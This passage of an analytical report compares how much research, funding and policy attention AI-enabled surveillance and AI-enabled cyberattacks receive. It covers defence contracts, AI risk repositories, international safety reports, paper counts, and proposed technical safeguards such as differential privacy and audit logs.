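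The Department's wish for control may also explain why it rejected Anthropic's terms but accepted OpenAI's. The dispute with Anthropic concerned both weapons and surveillance, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI's contract also covers both, but its weapons limit applies only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy already requires human control. The Department may have been willing to accept limits as long as a company didn't define them. If Parnell's denial was sincere, the dispute was about who gets to decide, and it isn't evidence that the Department planned to spy on Americans.

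### When governments limit their own surveillance

OpenAI's revised contract is a partial counterexample to the idea that governments resist limits on their own use of AI for surveillance. Within days of a public outcry, the Department agreed to wording that covers even the purchase of personal data. But the agreement applies only to the Department's use of OpenAI's systems, and only while the contract lasts.

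Lawmakers have gone further. In 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors banned city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The EU has also limited police use of face recognition, though with an exemption for national security. In both cases elected legislators restricted the agencies that carry out surveillance, so the conflict of interest is greatest for those agencies and the executives who direct them.

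Amodei notes that members of both parties in Congress oppose warrantless purchases of Americans' data. If Congress required a warrant for these purchases, the rule would apply whichever model an agency used, including an open-weight one.

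## How much research each risk receives

AI safety research might address surveillance and cyberattacks poorly because researchers give them too little attention. Attention is hard to measure, since "AI safety research" has no agreed boundary. A lawyer who studies police cameras may be working on AI-enabled surveillance without calling it AI safety. Several groups have counted risks, papers or experts' opinions, and their results depend heavily on what they counted.

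### Lists of AI risks

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collects published lists of AI risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the collection started with 43 lists in August 2024, and the team has expanded it three times since. The current version, described in *The AI risk repository*, has 74 lists and 1,725 risks in 24 categories. Neither surveillance nor cyberattacks has its own category.

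| Category | Share of lists that mention it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy through leaks or inference | 56% | 5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 6% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 4% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, including hacking | 26% | 5% |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 7% | 3% |

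About 44 lists mention something in the category that includes cyberattacks, and about 38 in the one that includes surveillance. But the first category also covers biological weapons and the second also covers fake news, so a list can be counted without mentioning cyberattacks or surveillance. The table therefore can't show which of the two risks appears more often. Some lists also mention surveillance under privacy or concentration of power. The MIT team gives "privacy" as an example of a word with two meanings, since it can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

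The average general list of AI risks covers only eight of the 24 categories. The categories that cover surveillance and cyberattacks each appear in more than half of the lists, so the people who write these lists probably haven't overlooked either danger.

This doesn't show how much research AI-enabled surveillance or cyberattacks have received. The team left out documents that weren't in English and documents about a single type of risk, so a book on police surveillance or a paper on AI-written malware would not count.

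Lists limited to catastrophic risks tend to omit surveillance. One of the lists added in December 2025 analyses six such risks, including attacks on computer systems, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but not surveillance.

Incident counts are also higher for cyberattacks than for surveillance. *RiskNet* (2026) collects AI incidents reported in the news and sorts them into the MIT categories. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18.2% of its incidents, and loss of privacy makes up 5.9%. The category that includes surveillance isn't among the six most common, so its share must be smaller still. The AI Incident Database, a similar collection, has 84 incidents under disinformation, surveillance and influence, and 193 under fraud and scams. But journalists can report only the surveillance that somebody discovers, so low counts are a weak reason to research surveillance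 less.

### Two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, devotes about seven pages to cyberattacks. Of the eight risks it covers, only loss of control gets more space. According to the report, criminals and state-backed groups are using AI in their operations, but nobody knows whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Reported attacks have increased, but better detection could explain some of the rise.

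The report has no section on surveillance. The 2025 edition covered privacy, but the report now covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so that it complements broader assessments such as the work of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. This division between frontier risks and broader effects follows the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. It named cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced AI, and listed privacy and human rights among AI's broader effects.

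The paper's stated focus also includes issues that remain particularly uncertain. Surveillance with language models should qualify, since hardly anyone has measured its effects. Such surveillance fits the paper's focus on the frontier less well, because the "Qianyue" monitoring program ran on a small open-weight model. The scope is therefore consistent, but it favours risks that need the newest models over risks that grow as older models become cheap.

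The UN panel has since published its own assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the panel. The executive summary mentions AI-assisted cyberattacks but not surveillance, although it warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture". The full report does include surveillance, which Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* lists, at large scale, among the human rights concerns the panel identified.

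The panel gave little space to either subject. Its findings on security and the environment together take up about three pages, as do its findings on human rights, information and democracy. According to a United Nations (2026) press release, the panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. Until then, the division of labour leaves policymakers with a detailed assessment of cyberattacks but only a brief one of surveillance.

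The more detailed assessment also went out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report*, which used evidence published before December 2025, found that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step range. Because AISI keeps testing new models, outsiders could see that the finding no longer held. If a model made a similar jump in its ability to investigate people, no regular public test would reveal it.

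### Counts of research papers

Studies that count AI safety papers usually sort them by method, not by the harm they address. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts them into nine groups, including interpretability (the study of how models work internally), robustness, and safety evaluations. Evaluations of hacking and evaluations of surveillance would go into the same group, so the study can't show how much work each risk received.

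*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by leading AI companies and American universities. It found that companies increasingly concentrate on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and give less attention to problems that appear in use. Surveillance probably receives less research as a result, because its harm depends so much on how people use a model after release.

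The privacy literature is large, but Du and colleagues found that most of it is about leaks of training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization*, after analysing 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that memorisation of training data gets far more attention than its share of the danger justifies, while researchers have neglected threats such as using a model to infer facts about people.

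Barez and colleagues tried to count research that could help people resist surveillance by searching the papers accepted at three major machine learning conferences for terms in four areas: privacy, the security of systems trained on many people's devices, interpretability, and tools that citizens can use themselves. They argue that mainstream research gives such safeguards limited attention.

The search probably overcounts relevant work. One of its terms, "attention head", refers to a component of language models, and most papers that use it have nothing to do with surveillance. Only five of the terms concern tools for citizens, such as "face obfuscation" and "invisibility cloak". The search would also miss a paper that measures deanonymisation without using any of the terms. Its results are better evidence of how popular certain techniques are than of how much research there is on surveillance.

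A more useful count would start with a fixed set of safety papers, such as all those the main companies and government institutes published in one year. Two people would read each paper and record whether it was about surveillance, cyberattacks or neither, and whether it measured a danger or tried to reduce it. None of the counts described here separates the two risks this way.

### Research that makes surveillance possible

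AI research also creates the tools that surveillance uses. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied this connection in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It covered more than 40,000 documents from three decades, including papers from one of the field's main conferences and the patents that cited them.

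Researchers first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. About 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents described ways to extract data about people, most often about their bodies. They then searched the full set of patents for words that indicate surveillance. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

The field grew a great deal in that time, which could explain much of the increase. But growth can't explain why most papers cited in patents were cited in at least one surveillance patent. This was true across institutions and countries, so the link isn't limited to a few unusual laboratories. The researchers also found that many documents called people "objects", which makes it harder to notice that a paper is about tracking humans.

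However, companies patent many inventions they never build, sometimes only to stop competitors from building them. A patent may also mention surveillance as one of several possible uses. Software that detects pedestrians, for example, can make cars safer. The study therefore shows that inventors saw uses for this research in surveillance, but not that the research was used to watch anyone.

Mainstream research also contributes to cyberattacks, since any work that makes models better at programming may help attackers. But developers test their models' hacking ability and publish the results, while computer vision researchers have no comparable duty to check whether a new tracking method would help the police follow demonstrators.

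### What experts worry about and what funders support

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Asked about the next 30 years, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said this about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. These answers don't show whether researchers worry more about surveillance or cyberattacks, because control of a population can also involve propaganda and the question about dangerous groups didn't focus on hacking.

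The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* comes closer to a direct ranking, although it isn't specific to AI. More than 900 experts rated the severity of 33 global risks. Cyber espionage and warfare ranked fifth over the next two years and ninth over the next ten. Censorship and surveillance, which the survey treated as one risk, didn't reach the top ten for either period. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can be very worried about surveillance and still consider war or extreme weather more severe.

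Some of the largest funding for AI safety is not aimed at either risk. In February 2025 the American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most of the areas concerned models that deceive people, resist oversight or work in ways that nobody understands. Neither surveillance nor cyberattacks was among the areas, although research on jailbreaks, which was included, could help prevent both.

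Governments support research on AI-enabled cyberattacks more explicitly than research on AI-enabled surveillance. AISI's 2025 research agenda lists cyber misuse among its main subjects, along with dangerous science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and the resilience of society. Surveillance by stalkers could come under criminal misuse, but surveillance by states has no obvious place in the agenda. The US defence research agency DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

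As part of the British government, AISI is also in an awkward position to study state surveillance. It can study how criminals and foreign hackers use AI without embarrassing the government, but a serious study of surveillance would have to consider what British police and intelligence agencies could do with the same models. Universities and private foundations are more independent, but they usually don't get early access to new models as AISI does.

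A comparison limited to AI safety grants would miss other funding for protection against surveillance. The US National Science Foundation has for years supported privacy and security research through a single programme. The Open Technology Fund, which also receives US government money, has supported tools such as Signal and Tor.

### Whether surveillance belongs to AI safety

Some people think that surveillance is neglected because AI safety developed around catastrophes and the loss of human control over AI. A cyberattack on a power grid, which could be sudden and deadly, fits that tradition better than a government gradually learning more about its citizens. Writers who want the field to concentrate on human extinction sometimes exclude surveillance explicitly. Others avoid it for tactical reasons, because campaigning against surveillance could antagonize intelligence agencies and reduce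 the influence safety researchers need on other risks.

Some people who study catastrophes don't consider surveillance a lesser problem. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and an unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes. AI-enabled surveillance could help create such a dystopia by letting a regime find every opponent before they could organise. However, Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if technology ever let a small group destroy civilisation, very extensive surveillance might be one of the few ways to stop them. Someone persuaded by this would see surveillance partly as a safety measure, and might be reluctant to make it harder.

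How much safety research each risk receives also depends on how AI safety is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* and found a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems. They argue that safety research is much broader than the study of existential risk. On their view, the field could include surveillance without changing its purpose.

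Another response to the claim that surveillance is neglected is that other disciplines already study it heavily. The journal *Surveillance & Society* has existed since 2002, and researchers hold a yearly symposium on technologies that protect privacy. Much of the best evidence on surveillance comes from outside AI safety, including the economists' study of Chinese protests and the legal research on self-censorship. On this view, the gap is in testing the newest models.

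Economists and lawyers study the social effects of surveillance, but their research can't replace testing AI models for surveillance risks before release. They usually study a technology years after its introduction, when there are purchase records or court cases to examine. They can't run pre-release tests themselves, and they rarely have the skills to build an agent that deanonymises people. Developers could run these tests but have set no threshold that would require them to. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the existing guardrails for surveillance uses of generative AI "deeply lacking".

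### Cyberattacks: more measurement than protection

For cyberattacks, the more common complaint is that researchers measure the danger well but do too little to reduce it. They do measure well what models can do in a laboratory, but they measure real-world harm less well. The *International AI Safety Report* could only estimate AI's influence on that harm from companies' threat reports. It judged that AI's contribution to the recent increase in stolen data and passwords was probably limited and less important than other causes.

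DARPA's competition shows that defensive research can work. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of those, or about 80%. In Anthropic's ledger of flaws found in real software, however, only about 4% were marked as fixed.

The comparison is rough, because DARPA could check a repair automatically and the planted flaws may have been easier. But the difference suggests that the main obstacle is the work maintainers have to do, rather than AI's ability to write a repair. The real program's maintainers have to confirm that the flaw exists, make sure the repair doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. More capability tests won't speed this up, but funding maintainers or researching how to check AI-written repairs might.

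### Technical defences against surveillance

Barez and colleagues propose a research programme to counter surveillance by governments. They identify four gaps: there is little evidence on whether public bodies use technical safeguards, some of the necessary techniques don't yet work on large models, agencies rarely enable the ones that do, and governments have far more data and money than the people they watch.

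One part of the programme is to make privacy protection work for very large models. The main technique is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result of a calculation hardly depends on any one person's data. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record. A method *M* has differential privacy at level *ε* if, for every set of possible results *S*,

*P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)*

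With *ε* at 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With *ε* at 3, it can make a result up to about 20 times as likely, which is much weaker protection. A smaller *ε* requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate. Barez and colleagues want a way to train models with billions of parameters while losing less than 3% of their accuracy.

Differential privacy works against surveillance only if whoever holds the data is required to apply it. It also suits statistics better than searches. A city could use it to publish travel patterns without exposing any passenger, but it is no use to a police force looking for one passenger, because it is designed to hide individuals. Barez and colleagues accept that it can't stop a government from installing cameras.

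Their proposed audit logs may be more useful against the police. Each time a system produced a result, it would add an entry to the log with a cryptographic proof that outsiders could check without seeing the personal data. The log could provide the missing count of face recognition searches if the law required agencies to keep it and they had no unlogged system.

Another part of the programme would make automated decisions easier to challenge. Researchers would develop explanations with a mathematical guarantee, for example that a person's ethnicity could change a risk score by no more than a set amount. A court could then check whether a welfare agency's system discriminated. But an accurate and unbiased system can still be used to repress people, so these explanations would help someone wrongly flagged more than a correctly identified dissident.

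The last part consists of tools for citizens, such as phone software that disguises faces in photos as people take them, or that hides patterns in internet traffic. Barez and colleagues concede that such tools shift the burden onto individuals and that the people with the fewest resources may benefit least.

They also respond to five objections, one of which is that the real problem is policy. They reply that regulators need technical means to check whether an agency obeys the law. This argument is convincing where regulators are independent, but it offers little to people in a country whose regulators answer to the security services.

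Critics might also say that safeguards legitimize uses that governments should ban. Barez and colleagues agree that some uses deserve a ban, but point out that society hasn't agreed on whether to ban others and that governments don't always enforce bans. A third objection is that explanations can leak private information or mislead, so Barez and colleagues want guarantees that independent testers have tried to break.

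The objection that citizens will always lose an arms race against the state is harder to answer. Barez and colleagues cite the encryption program PGP and the anonymity network Tor as cheap tools that shifted power towards citizens. But encryption favours their argument, because a well-encrypted message can stay secret for decades, while a photo altered to defeat face recognition may fail against the next program. Tools that hide internet traffic in transit may therefore be more worth investing in than tools that alter photos people have already published.

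Barez and colleagues welcome AI models that run on people's own devices, because a person's questions then never reach a company or government that could store them. They still want central safeguards, since most AI runs on companies' servers. Some people argue that these safeguards will become unnecessary once everyone can run AI locally. This argument is weakened by the fact that AI companies can't see who is using a local model, whether that person is a dissident or someone carrying out surveillance.
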